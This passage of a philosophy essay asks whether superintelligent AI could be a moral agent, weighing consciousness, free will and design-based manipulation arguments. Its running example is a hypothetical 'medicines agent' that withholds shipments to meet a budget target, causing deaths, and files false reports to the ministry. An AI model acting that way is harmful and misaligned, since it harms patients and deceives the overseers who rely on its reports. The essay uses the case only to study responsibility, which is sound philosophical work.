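Fiction makes it easier to imagine a machine with human features. In the novel *2001*, Arthur C. Clarke describes HAL's conflict from the inside, and Dennett asks whether Clarke is assuming more than we should allow him. Philosophers can also give a machine human features by definition. Schwitzgebel and Garza's "human-grade" artificial intelligence, for example, explicitly includes a human capacity for joy and suffering, so imagining it reveals little about a superintelligent agent that lacks this capacity.

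The charge can also be made against people who expect too much of intelligence. They might conclude that a superintelligent agent would have to be a moral agent because they cannot imagine a brilliant mind without a conscience. DeBaets criticises the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec for arguing that more computing power will lead to superhuman intelligence and so to agency. She also rejects J. Storrs Hall's belief that superhuman machines would naturally develop strong moral agency because it would help them succeed. In her view, intelligence does not produce a moral agent by itself, just as a forest does not build a house. Deep Blue is a real, small-scale example of great skill without moral agency.

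### When the charge succeeds

Some people who deny moral agency to machines do not base that denial on what they can imagine. Bryson, for example, assumes that people may be able to build machines with the necessary capacities, so she cannot be failing to imagine them.

In *Can machines be people*, Robert Sparrow responds to a similar charge, that people might fail to recognise intelligent machines as persons because of something like racism. He accepts that human reactions to machines could be mistaken, but says his argument is about when it makes sense to apply concepts such as grief and remorse, not about human psychology. In his view, we could recognise a machine as a person only through such concepts. He leaves open the possibility of machines with moral standing that humans could not recognise. He also suggests that we may be unable to seriously believe some things we can imagine, in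 which case imagining a machine as a person would not be enough to make sense of treating it as one.

Critics can still dispute Sparrow's reasons for tying these concepts so closely to human life, but telling him to use more imagination would not settle that dispute.

To test the charge against a particular denial, we can remove every statement about what someone can picture, foresee or find believable. If what remains gives reasons why every moral agent must have a certain feature and why nothing artificial could have it, the charge fails, and critics have to show what is wrong with those reasons. If no such reasons remain, the charge succeeds, but this does not show that any machine is or could be a moral agent.

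Philosophy Now's *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics* describes a conservative view that robots can never have genuine moral status, however intelligent they become, because they lack biological structure and are just mechanisms. The charge that this denial is a failure of imagination defeats the view as stated, because the view doesn't explain why moral agents need biological structure, and calling robots "just mechanisms" only encourages us to picture clocks and mousetraps. A defender could add that moral agents must be conscious and that only living things can be conscious. The charge would not defeat that argument, but critics could dispute both premises.

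The charge does not defeat *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), which bases its denial on Turing's halting problem. The theorem does not depend on what people can imagine. The argument built on it has other faults, but imagining a better computer would not expose them.

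## Does moral agency require consciousness?

Of the usual criteria for moral agency, phenomenal consciousness could exclude superintelligent agents most completely. An agent could be superintelligent without experiencing anything. If moral agency requires consciousness, such an agent is not a moral agent, however intelligent it is.

Machines may already be conscious in another sense of the word. The philosopher Ned Block calls a mental state access conscious when other mental processes, such as memory and reasoning, can use its content. The medicines agent seems to have something like this, since its forecast of the deaths affects both its shipments and its false reports. Semler thinks moral agents clearly need access consciousness, so the dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience.

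Cases that seem to prove that moral agency requires consciousness often involve people who lack both consciousness and the ability to think about what they are doing. In 1987, a Canadian, Ken Parks, drove to his mother-in-law's house and killed her, apparently while sleepwalking. A jury acquitted him. In *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, Hatcher begins with Parks and argues that people can be blameworthy only for responding to a reason of which they are conscious. But if Parks was asleep, he could not think about what he was doing or take in anyone's pleas. His case therefore doesn't show whether he would have been to blame if he could have done both without experiencing anything.

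### Himma and Bernáth on blame

Kenneth Einar Himma says in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that moral agency requires two capacities. The first is the capacity to choose one's acts freely. If an attacker injects someone with a drug that causes uncontrollable rage, the victim does not freely choose what they do next. The second is knowledge of right and wrong, which includes understanding moral concepts and basic principles, and noticing which facts make a principle relevant. A person with this knowledge can tell that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to someone.

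Neither description mentions consciousness, but Himma thinks both capacities require it, as does accountability. In his view, praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame, so it would be irrational to censure an unconscious machine, however sophisticated its computations.

Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, supports this view with an example in which you blame someone for her misconduct. She agrees that you have good reason to be angry and promises to do better, but feels nothing. You might wonder why you blamed her instead of simply explaining what was wrong with her act. If the act was evil, you would still want her to feel bad about it. Bernáth concludes that the purpose of blame is to cause painful moral emotions, so it makes no sense to blame a being that cannot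 have them.

The example shows that blaming such a person would be unsatisfying, but not that she wasn't responsible. Her coldness might even make us think worse of her. Blame can also have other aims, such as getting a wrongdoer to admit the wrong and make up for it, and she seems able to do both. Semler similarly accepts that some responses to a nonconscious agent, such as praise meant to make it happy, would be out of place, but argues that the agent could still deserve praise.

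### Véliz's moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) applies the philosophical idea of zombies to ethics. Moral zombies give to charity, protect vulnerable people and betray their friends just as humans do, but never feel pleasure, pain, guilt or compassion. Véliz accepts that they could do great good or harm, as a hurricane can do harm, but thinks it is incoherent to regard them as moral agents.

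1. A moral agent must be able to govern itself by moral reasons and answer to others for its conduct.
2. A being can act for a moral reason only if something matters to it.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel pleasure or pain.
4. Moral zombies cannot feel pleasure or pain.
5. Therefore, moral zombies cannot act for moral reasons and are not moral agents.

Véliz reaches the first step by considering eight meanings of "autonomy" that Arpaly distinguished. Most do not help to identify moral agents. For example, even a tornado is autonomous if the word means not needing help, and few adults are if it means living up to the ideals of Aristotle or Nietzsche. Véliz keeps two meanings, self-governance and reasons-responsiveness, and argues that the first depends on the second. Accountability also depends on reasons-responsiveness, because a being cannot answer to others unless it can recognise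 their moral claims.

The second and third steps connect reasons-responsiveness with sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Suppose a zombie steps on your foot and moves when you say it hurts. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to your reason, since it has never felt pain. When people consider hurting someone, they may flinch because they remember what pain is like. Like Hume, Véliz thinks that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally. She does not require experience of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

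If the argument works, it moves Moor's bright line. Moor thought a machine could be an explicit ethical agent without being conscious. Véliz denies this and treats explicit and full ethical agents as a single category.

Some of her examples show a different failing. She wrote in 2021 that a killer robot cannot reconsider its purpose and become a pacifist, and that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. Language models now often change their answers when someone gives them reasons. A moral zombie would, by definition, be as open to persuasion as a human. So these examples do not show that a moral agent needs sentience.

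The claim that feelings guide moral action also has a problem. The zombie feels nothing, yet it avoids hurting people as reliably as a human does, so feeling is not the only thing that can guide moral action. Véliz can answer that feeling is part of what it is to value something. In her view, the "values" of a machine that feels nothing are only items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. But that answer restates the third step, which still needs an argument.

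### Rodogno on what "wrong" means

According to Semler, Raffaele Rodogno argues that people can use the concept "morally wrong" correctly only if they know when certain emotions are appropriate. Rodogno compares this with the concept "red". A blind woman with a device that tells her the frequency of the light from anything she touches could say which things are red and draw most of the conclusions that sighted people draw. But she could not grasp how colours affect mood, because that depends on what they look like. Similarly, Rodogno thinks a being without moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means.

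Semler replies that Rodogno asks too much. It is implausible that the blind woman, or Mary, the colour scientist in the black-and-white room, lacks the concept of red altogether. The blind woman could also learn that blue makes people calm, and even why. Whether a machine without feelings could use the moral word "wrong" correctly may be an open empirical question, which nobody should answer in advance.

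Rodogno also argues that people need emotions to learn the concept. Semler answers that a machine might learn it from examples or definitions instead. It also isn't obvious that someone must feel an emotion to learn when it is appropriate. For example, a judge who has never wanted revenge can learn when a victim's anger is justified.

### Semler's robot

To test the requirement more generally, Semler imagines philosophers helping engineers build a robot. The engineers can give it many sophisticated capacities, but not consciousness. Semler argues that the robot could still have the four capacities that moral agency requires.

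Philosophers usually explain intentional action in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, and Semler argues that these need not feel like anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and acts on that belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard. She may feel pleased when she gets one, but the pleasure comes from satisfying her desire and is not the desire itself.

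Pain seems to be the hardest moral concept for the robot to acquire. Semler points out that people know their own pain by feeling it, but can think about other people's pain without feeling it. The robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and that pain changes how people act. Semler thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

Semler divides reasons-responsiveness into three parts and illustrates two of them with an example. Aleks can walk home by a short route that will injure a bystander or a longer one that will hurt nobody. He must notice that the short route will injure someone and count this as a reason against taking it. He must also be able to change his decision when the reasons change. Véliz would add that he must feel moved by the reason. But people sometimes follow their reasoning against their feelings, and feelings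 such as fear can make their decisions worse. Semler says that if we learned that someone had made a series of careful, flexible moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we would not conclude that they had been unresponsive to reasons.

Semler bases moral understanding on a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, which include following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining it in one's own words and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. All of these are abilities to reason. Critics reply that understanding also requires empathy, often citing psychopathy as evidence, but Semler says other deficits might explain how people with psychopathy behave. A robot could have cognitive empathy, the ability to work out how others feel, without sharing their feelings.

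Semler also argues that experience contributes less to understanding than it seems to. Mel cannot know what depression is like from feeling ordinary sadness. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, but people can still understand why causing it is wrong.

However, all these people have felt something. Véliz thinks a moral agent needs some acquaintance with pleasure and pain, from which it can extend its understanding to unfamiliar cases. Semler acknowledges that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so the claim that one could is partly speculative. The same worry applies to Kaitlyn. Her belief about Switzerland may not feel like anything, but perhaps only a conscious being can have beliefs at all. Semler answers that the main theories define belief by what it represents, how it shows in behaviour or what it causes, without reference to experience.

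### Motivation and "true" moral agency

Semler argues that a robot with all four capacities could have a motive to do what is right even if it felt nothing. People do not always act for pleasure. They sometimes help others for the others' sake, and Kantians think reason alone can move us to obey the moral law. The robot could likewise want people to be well off. It might even be less selfish than a human, because getting what it wanted for itself would bring it no pleasure.

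Some critics will say this robot is a moral agent only in a diluted sense, because truly moral actions are conscious ones. Semler asks them to explain what makes conscious actions special. If only those actions count, people may not be moral agents when they act without conscious experience of what they are doing. For example, a driver who brakes for a child before feeling anything would get no moral credit.

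Semler accepts that the argument will not persuade people who base responsibility on emotions. The stronger version of its conclusion is that the robot would be a moral agent, and the weaker version is that defenders of the consciousness requirement must now identify a capacity that moral agency requires and explain why that capacity depends on consciousness. The examples support the weaker version better, because every person in them is conscious.

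Other philosophers have begun to cite Semler's argument, for example in *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper on AI systems that feel nothing, but no one seems to have published a detailed reply yet. Bernáth's earlier point about care robots would be a good start for one. A care robot might follow every rule of good care without knowing why the rules are good. People know why because they have experienced how much rudeness and indifference can hurt, and they can use such experiences to revise the morality they inherited. Semler could answer that a robot might learn the same things from what patients tell it. The two would then disagree about whether a robot that had only heard about suffering would really know why it mattered.

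### Trying to avoid the question of feeling

In *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, Tollon (2019) argues that moral agency should not depend on hidden mental states. Tollon is responding to Johnson, who requires moral agents to have beliefs, desires and an intention to act. We cannot observe other people's mental states directly. We infer them from what people do and from our own case, so we can never prove that anyone else has them. If moral agency required mental states that we could verify, we could not count other humans as moral agents, and any good theory has to count them. Tollon therefore proposes judging humans and machines alike by what we can observe.

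This argument confuses what makes something a moral agent with how we find out whether it is one. Murder requires a guilty mind, which jurors have to infer from the evidence, and they could be wrong. Consciousness could likewise be a condition of moral agency that we can never verify with certainty. As with TJ, the argument shows only that it would be unfair to demand proof.

Bernáth finds another argument, based on consequences, in the work of Dennett and the legal theorist Jaap Hage. They think science gives us no reason to believe that conscious experience as such causes anything we do, so whether an agent has it cannot matter for responsibility. On their view, we hold people responsible because the practice has good effects, and if holding unconscious machines responsible also had good effects, they would be responsible too.

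Bernáth objects that accepting this argument means giving up the widely shared moral intuition that consciousness matters and relying on the more disputed one that someone is responsible if blaming them has good effects. When we ask whether a minister is responsible for a shortage, we ask what the minister knew and did, not whether blaming them would be useful. This is a good objection to Dennett and Hage, but it doesn't apply to Semler, who appeals to an agent's capacities rather than the effects of blaming it.

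### Corporations

People already hold companies responsible, though companies apparently have no experiences of their own. They may blame an oil company for a spill even after everyone who worked on the rig has left. The philosopher Peter French argued that a company's internal decision-making procedures give it beliefs and desires, and later philosophers have added counterparts of anger and regret. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, asks whether machines could be responsible if companies can. If a company is a moral agent without being conscious, then moral agency does not require consciousness.

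The usual reply to the example of companies is that their members are conscious. Bernáth finds it plausible that a group can be responsible only because its members are conscious. Semler acknowledges that this reply can be made and does not rely on the example.

Suppose a company replaces its staff with software, one job at a time, while its procedures and decisions stay the same. If the company was a moral agent at first, anyone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness must say that it stopped being one at some point, perhaps when the last human left. They could argue that an oil spill could no longer matter to anyone in the company. A superintelligent agent has no members either. It may have learned about suffering from the words of millions of people, but unlike a company's employees, those people cannot object when it makes a decision.

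*Zombies Incorporated* argues that companies are not agents in the way humans are, because any agent with a psychology like ours deserves an important kind of moral concern and companies do not. It suggests that companies merely mimic agency, because they have no experiences. There may still be practical reasons to praise and blame them, partly as a bluff, since this may make them behave better.

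If that is right, companies do not support Semler's position. But this argument depends on whether companies deserve moral concern, and a being that does not deserve it might still be able to do wrong. The argument shows at most that companies are not agents like us, and they might still be moral agents of another kind.

### Where the two sides part

Even if Semler and Véliz agreed about everything a moral zombie does and knows, they would still disagree about the third step in Véliz's argument, that nothing matters to a being that cannot feel pleasure or pain. For Semler, a being acts for a moral reason if it wants others to be well off and acts on that desire because it believes that helping is right. Véliz would say that a being that feels nothing doesn't really want anything. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, notes that on some plausible views autonomy entails phenomenal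 consciousness. On those views, a machine without experience could not govern itself.

Each side tries to place the burden of proof on the other. Semler asks why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and how having felt some pain would help an agent understand the rest of morality. Bernáth thinks consciousness so obviously matters to morality that only very strong arguments could show otherwise. But this may seem obvious partly because every moral agent we have known was conscious.

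Suppose a health minister with a normal past loses all conscious experience overnight but otherwise functions exactly as before. The next morning, the minister lets a region run short of medicine. If the minister is responsible because of pain they felt years ago, their responsibility seems to depend on the knowledge that pain left behind, which a machine might get in another way. If the minister is not responsible, experience must add something to a decision that would have been the same without it. Véliz could say that it adds caring. Whether that is convincing depends on whether one thinks caring is a feeling or a matter of what one wants and does.

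### What evidence could settle

No experiment will settle whether caring has to involve feeling. Evidence could help determine whether a particular machine feels anything, but at present it helps very little. In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, McClelland (2024) describes a division between biological views, which are sceptical of conscious machines, and functional views, which are more sympathetic. McClelland argues that both sides overestimate what the evidence shows and that agnosticism is the only justifiable position.

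If McClelland is right, the consciousness requirement does not justify ruling out superintelligent moral agents in advance, because that would also require knowing that no artificial agent could be conscious. Even Véliz, who suspects that sentience may require a body like ours, allows that robots might one day be sentient and have values of their own. Anyone who accepts both the requirement and McClelland's agnosticism should be just as agnostic about whether a superintelligent agent that met every other criterion was a moral agent.

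*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that different theories suggest different signs of consciousness, and that it is doubtful whether those signs mean the same thing in AI. It proposes turning to questions about valence, meaning whether a system's states are good or bad for that system, which it considers easier to answer. The paper is about how people should treat AI, but the distinction between consciousness and valence also matters for moral agency. An agent that consciously saw colours but never felt good or bad would fail Véliz's test, and so would an agent with counterparts of pleasure and pain that it did not experience.

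What a machine says about itself is weak evidence of consciousness, because a system trained on human writing could describe guilt well by drawing on what people have written about it. Using the word "wrong" perfectly in thousands of unfamiliar cases would show competence, but it would support Semler's claim about moral concepts only if we knew that the machine was not conscious, and a defender of the consciousness requirement could reply that it might be. Even if everyone agreed that the machine felt nothing, they could still disagree about whether it was a moral agent. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that people can attribute a morality to an AI system, in a social sense, without evidence that it is conscious, but leaves open whether full moral agency requires more.

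### If the medicines agent felt nothing

Suppose the medicines agent experienced nothing when it let the region run short. On Himma's view, the patients' families would be irrational to condemn it, since it could not feel ashamed. Véliz would say that the deaths were only numbers to it, even if it could describe the patients' suffering in detail. She would want the inquiry to look for the people who designed the agent, put it in charge and failed to supervise it.

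Semler would have the inquiry ask more about the agent itself, such as whether it treated the deaths as a reason to send the medicines but decided against it, or never treated them as a reason at all. The inquiry could also ask the agent to explain why the false reports wronged the ministry, and whether it recognised that the families deserved compensation. If the agent had all four capacities, it could be as responsible as a minister without feeling any remorse, although Semler thinks there would still be grounds for reserving some decisions for humans.

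The inquiry would probably not know whether the agent felt anything, but it could still put Semler's questions to the agent and check the answers against its records. Véliz places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that a machine is sentient, so however good the agent's answers were, she would presumably regard it as a tool until someone met that burden.

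## Can a designed agent be free enough to be responsible?

Suppose the inquiry found that the medicines agent understood why the shortage was wrong. A defender could still say that the agent was never free to do anything else. This might mean that it only followed its program, that it has no free will, or that someone else gave it its values. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others. For example, a secretly brainwashed person follows no program and may weigh options and act on decisions like anyone else, but we might still excuse them.

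### Only following a program

*Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) uses Gary Drescher's distinction between situation-action machines and choice machines. A situation-action machine follows rules for responding to particular stimuli, which is often what people picture when they say that a machine only follows its program. A choice machine assigns values to possible outcomes and selects the action with the best expected result, so it can cope with circumstances for which nobody wrote a rule. A superintelligent agent would have to be more like a choice machine, since rigid rules would be of little use in unfamiliar situations.

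Gordon answers the objection with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It beat an earlier version, which had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. Its programmers could not have told it which moves to play, though they did decide that it should try to win.

The fact that every step of AlphaGo Zero's computation follows a program doesn't settle whether it makes choices, just as the chemistry of a doctor's neurons doesn't settle whether she does. One might object that a fixed process leaves no room for choice, or that programmers picked the goal. The first objection is about free will and the second is about where the agent's values came from, rather than about the program itself.

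### What critics have to show about free will

Some critics say that robots cannot be moral agents because only humans have free will. Gordon replies that these critics must first show both that humans have free will and that moral agency requires it. Many philosophers doubt that humans have free will, because physical causes seem to determine what people do, and philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt have questioned whether moral agency requires it.

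This reply limits the kind of freedom critics can require for moral agency, though it doesn't show that a machine could be free. Critics agree that ordinary adults are moral agents, so they can't require a freedom that ordinary adults lack. If they require a will that nothing causes, they may exclude humans too. If they require something more modest, such as the ability to consider options and act on one's decision, they need to explain why no machine could have it.

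### List's three conditions

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) defends a modest account of this kind. He starts with the distinctions that judges draw, such as between a planned crime and harm caused by a sleepwalker. Judges don't ask whether the criminal could break the laws of nature or had control over everything that shaped their character. List argues that a being has free will if it meets three conditions.

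- Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action to choose from.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Like Dennett, List asks whether we can best explain a system by treating it as an agent that makes choices. But he takes the success of such an explanation only as evidence that the system is such an agent, just as a driving licence is only evidence that someone can drive.

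An AI system could meet the condition of intentional agency if some of its internal states represented how things are and others represented how things should be. Critics say that language models merely produce statistically likely text. Christian List, following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, answers that a system trained to predict text might form beliefs because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual artificial neurons in language models that reliably encode places and dates.

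The condition of alternative possibilities looks harder for a computer to meet, because the complete state of its circuits may fix what it does next. List answers that several next steps may still be possible if we specify only what the system believes and wants, because many different circuit states are compatible with the same beliefs and desires. List thinks free will depends on what is possible at this level of description, as long as it gives the best explanation of what the system does. Explaining why people voted for one party, for example, already assumes that they could have voted for another.

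A critic could object that this makes freedom a product of incomplete description. A coin toss also has two possible outcomes if we leave out the force of the flick, but the coin has no choice. List can reply that nobody explains a coin toss by citing the coin's goals. This reply won't satisfy someone who thinks a free agent must be able to do otherwise given the whole state of the universe. But that stricter requirement would threaten human freedom just as much, and List reports that almost 60% of philosophers in a recent survey were compatibilists, who think free will and determinism can both be true.

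Causal control requires that the agent would not have acted as it did without the relevant mental state, and that it would have acted the same way in similar circumstances with that state. List gives the example of raising his arm to vote in a committee. He would not have raised it without intending to vote yes, and with that intention he would have raised it even if his neurons had been in a slightly different state. Engineers might be able to test the medicines agent in this way. If it withheld the shipments to meet a budget target, it should resume them when the target is removed, and it should still withhold them if the target remains and other details change slightly.

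List thinks we are justified in ascribing free will to a system only when treating it as an agent explains its behaviour clearly better than a mechanical description does, as it does with humans. He therefore doesn't ascribe free will to every optimising machine. We can describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be warmer, but a mechanical description is simpler and explains its behaviour at least as well. He says the same of a chess computer that picks the highest-scoring move. In his view, free will also comes in degrees and doesn't require unpredictability. His friends know what he likes, so they can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he still chooses it.

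Firm values do not take away an agent's freedom either. Martin Luther is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to withdraw his criticism of the Church. Dennett took this as a free choice by someone who had no alternative. List thinks Luther had an alternative, but could not have taken it without abandoning his values.

On List's account, free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. It is a capacity we cite to explain behaviour, and great apes plausibly have it, but they are not responsible because they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. The medicines agent could likewise have free will and not be responsible if it had no grasp of right and wrong. List's three conditions for free will also do not restrict how an agent came by its desires, so someone whose desires a hypnotist implanted last night could meet them all.

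### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that this variation is not choice and that language models are not fit subjects of moral responsibility.

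Keshet's argument rests on what he calls commitment-bearing agency. An agent of this kind treats its actions as its own and can justify or disown them. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend expresses a commitment, even if a bad one, but someone who knocks the friend over during an epileptic seizure does not. Keshet says this agency is the form of free will that matters for responsibility, and that it requires two things.

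One requirement is intrinsic intentionality, meaning that the agent's thoughts are about things for the agent itself, and not only for people who interpret it. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning, because the reading means nothing to it. The other requirement is the capacity for self-attributed action. A person who promises to help someone move house knows that they are the one who has to turn up, and can later recognise that they failed. Keshet thinks language models have neither.

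He is right that randomness is not freedom, but List would agree, and so would most people who think that machines could be free. Developers can also switch the randomness off so that the model always produces the most likely token, and neither philosopher would change his verdict on the model if they did. The dispute therefore depends entirely on whether language models lack intrinsic intentionality and ownership of what they do.

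Keshet concludes that language models never recognise a reason as a reason, mainly because of how they work. They learn statistical patterns in text, and even the ones that reason step by step choose between candidate answers by likelihood, consistency or an external score. However, a description of how a system produces each token doesn't settle whether a higher-level description in terms of reasons is also true. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete for current systems. He says that sampling plays no part in training, but developers now also train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training reinforces the successful ones.

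His best evidence concerns behaviour. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. This would be a serious failing in a moral agent. But people can test whether a particular system can notice such a conflict and stick to a resolution, and the results may differ between systems.

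Keshet limits his conclusion to systems that are trained to predict the next token and generate their output by sampling, including those that also process images or sound. If his claims about such systems are true, the conclusion would cover a superintelligent agent of that kind, but not one built differently. The requirement of commitment-bearing agency, however, applies to every agent. An inquiry could ask whether the medicines agent recognises the false reports as something it did, whether it defends or disowns them, and whether disowning them changes what it does next. Keshet would warn that a system can simulate all of this. He would then have to say what the simulation leaves out, and "meaning for the system itself" is hard to explain without returning to the disagreement over consciousness.

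### The manipulation argument

An agent could meet both List's and Keshet's conditions and still have an excuse. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) retells a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele about two colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann loves hard work, while Beth has a fuller life and works less. When the dean cannot persuade Beth to change, the dean hires scientists to secretly alter her values to match Ann's. Beth wakes up surprised but delighted, and devotes herself to philosophy. She reasons as well as Ann does and endorses her new values just as fully. Mele thinks that Beth, unlike Ann, largely does not govern herself.

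*Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) uses Mele's account of autonomy to argue in four steps that robots could not be responsible.

1. If someone secretly replaces a person's values, the person is not responsible for what they then do because of the new values.
2. This is true even if the person reasons well and endorses the new values, so the excuse must lie in how they acquired them.
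3. Designers give a machine its values, as the scientists gave Beth hers.
4. Therefore, a designed machine is not responsible for what it does because of those values, even if it has every other capacity that moral agency requires.

This argument is harder to answer than Johnson's claim that computers lack freely formed intentions, because Hakli and Mäkelä grant the machine all the capacities on the usual list. Greater intelligence would not make the machine responsible, since making Beth cleverer would not give her back her old values. Hakli and Mäkelä also accept that people could be responsible in a deterministic world, provided their choices come from goals and values that are authentically theirs.

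Courtenage distinguishes limiting what someone can do from interfering with how they choose. Suppose a man secretly makes sure that you can do nothing except harm your neighbour, but lets you pick the method. You may still be responsible if you wanted to harm your neighbour. If he instead alters your mind so that you can't conceive of doing anything else, the choice is no longer yours. Courtenage thinks that designing a machine interferes with its choices in this second way. Building in randomness would not free it, because the designers would also have decided that it should obey the random result.

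Courtenage makes an exception for companies because, although people design them too, their members bring in values that the founders did not choose. He concedes that a design might constrain a machine too little to excuse it. A robot whose only instruction was to make people happy by being happy itself would have to work out what that involved. He suspects that such a machine would be responsible past some threshold, but he doesn't say where the threshold lies or assume that general intelligence would put a machine past it.

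### Having no earlier self to override

Beth lost the values she had before the scientists arrived. A new machine may not be in her position, because it has no earlier values to lose.

Benjamin Matheson's *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Machines* (2012) distinguishes strong programming from weak programming. Bert is strongly programmed to reason selfishly, and the programming blocks any unselfish thought he is about to have. Cathy is weakly programmed. Her programmers arranged her brain early in life so that she would probably grow up selfish, but a kind friend could still have changed her. Matheson thinks that manipulation excuses people when it overrides something in their character. Bert's programming does this, but Cathy's helped to form the only character she has. He concludes that androids like Cathy could be responsible, and suspects that people who disagree are imagining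 a soul that the programming suppresses.

Other stories make that diagnosis less convincing. Mele imagines a goddess-like being, Diana, who knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and all its laws. She assembles a human embryo atom by atom so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who does exactly what she wants all his life. Ernie has no earlier character for her to override, yet many people hesitate to hold him responsible. Their reason may be that everything he does is part of someone else's plan, and they can think this without believing in souls.

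Philosophers disagree about whether Beth and Ernie are responsible. Frankfurt thinks both could be, because he holds that responsibility depends on what people are like, not on how they came to be that way. John Martin Fischer excuses people whose values someone has overridden, but not people whose creators gave them their first values. Derk Pereboom describes a man called Plum, who commits murder forty years after neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to be selfish. Pereboom thinks it would have made no difference to Plum's responsibility if they had programmed him a few seconds before the murder instead.

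Fischer's position fits most of our other judgements. If Ernie grew up among us, made friends and broke promises, it would be strange to treat him as a permanent victim of hypnosis. But Fischer's position is easier to accept for creators who foresee little than for Diana, who foresees everything. The developers of a superintelligent agent would be somewhere in between, probably far from Diana, because they would know the goals they had tried to give it but not most of what it would do.

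How designers treat a machine is also a separate question from how the machine treats others. Bartek Chomanski argues that it would be manipulative to create artificial people who find their deepest fulfilment in serving humans. Even if designers do wrong such a servant by making it, the servant might still be to blame for poisoning a guest.

### Upbringing, evolution and machines that evolve

A common reply to the manipulation argument extends Sullins's point that upbringing and biology also shape human goals. Behdadi and Munthe observe that a condition that excludes machines because they are designed may therefore exclude humans too.

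Gudmunsen thinks there is a real difference and tries to state it exactly. Many things contribute to any action, but its "causal source" is the one most reliably connected with it across different circumstances. When you go home, the source is normally your decision, because in most circumstances you would go if you had decided to and would not go otherwise. According to Gudmunsen, an agent is not responsible for an action if its source is something another agent did. The manipulator doesn't have to intend the result. If Diana knows that implanting the embryo will also change the mother's values, she manipulates the mother even if she doesn't aim to change them.

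Under this rule, most parents do not take away their children's responsibility, because they influence a great deal but reliably fix only a few habits and tastes. A cult that indoctrinates children from birth might fix enough to excuse the children. Evolution gives humans strong desires, such as for sugar and salt, but it does not take away anyone's autonomy because it is not an agent.

Designers are usually the source of what their machines do, so Gudmunsen agrees with Hakli and Mäkelä about most machines. But he rejects their general conclusion, because people could design a machine whose values came from something other than an agent. Pure chance could supply such values, but it is unlikely to produce a machine that responds to moral reasons. He therefore proposes letting artificial organisms evolve, as artificial life researchers already do with simple ones. Humans acquired their independence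 and sensitivity to moral reasons through evolution, and machines might too. He accepts that an evolved machine might respond to only some moral reasons and fall short of moral agency. He would still value such a machine, because a mind with its own moral outlook could expose biases that all humans share.

The proposal must answer Hew's point about evolutionary computing, where programmers decide which candidates survive. If programmers keep only the organisms that cooperate, and this reliably produces cooperative ones, the programmers seem to be the source of the cooperation. Evolution would free the machines only if it were so open-ended that the programmers' decisions didn't determine the outcome. But then nobody could guarantee that the outcome would be moral.

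Gudmunsen's rule also has an awkward consequence for good teaching. Suppose a mother teaches so well that her son would have grown up honest in almost any circumstances. If her teaching is more reliably connected with his honesty than his own reasoning is, the son gets no credit under the rule for telling the truth. Most people would praise him anyway, at least if she taught him by giving reasons he could examine and reject. It may matter less whether another agent shaped someone's values than whether the shaping went through their own judgement, which the scientists bypassed entirely in Beth's case.

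That distinction can apply to machines, though not easily. Before training, a machine has no judgement to appeal to, so developers cannot reason with it about its first values, just as parents cannot reason with a newborn. Later they may be able to, and then we can ask, as Dennett did of HAL, whether good reasons could still change its mind. If the medicines agent had been given good objections to its indifference and dismissed them, it would have much less of an excuse than Beth.

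### An agent that can rewrite its own goals

A superintelligent agent might be able to change its own values. Shulman and colleagues point out that work on machine ethics tends to assume that humans design artificial agents and that the agents cannot alter their own architecture. Both assumptions may be false for a superintelligent agent, since other machines might design it and it might redesign itself. They conclude that its goals must be "reflectively consistent", meaning that the agent must not want to replace them.

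Courtenage argues, much as Hew did for learning systems, that such an agent would not be free of its designers' influence, because it would judge every revision by standards that came from its original design. On this view, even the goals it kept after examining them would not be its own.

People face the same regress. A woman who gives up the religion of her childhood relies on ideas about evidence and fairness that she also learned from others. Nobody can revise their values without relying on some they already hold. We still think her beliefs are more her own than before, because she tested them against books, arguments and experiences that her parents did not control, and she might have reached a different conclusion. If an agent revised its goals in light of what it learned, they could become more its own in the same way. After enough revisions, its designers' decisions might be little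 help in predicting what it would do, and on Gudmunsen's rule they would no longer be the source of its actions.

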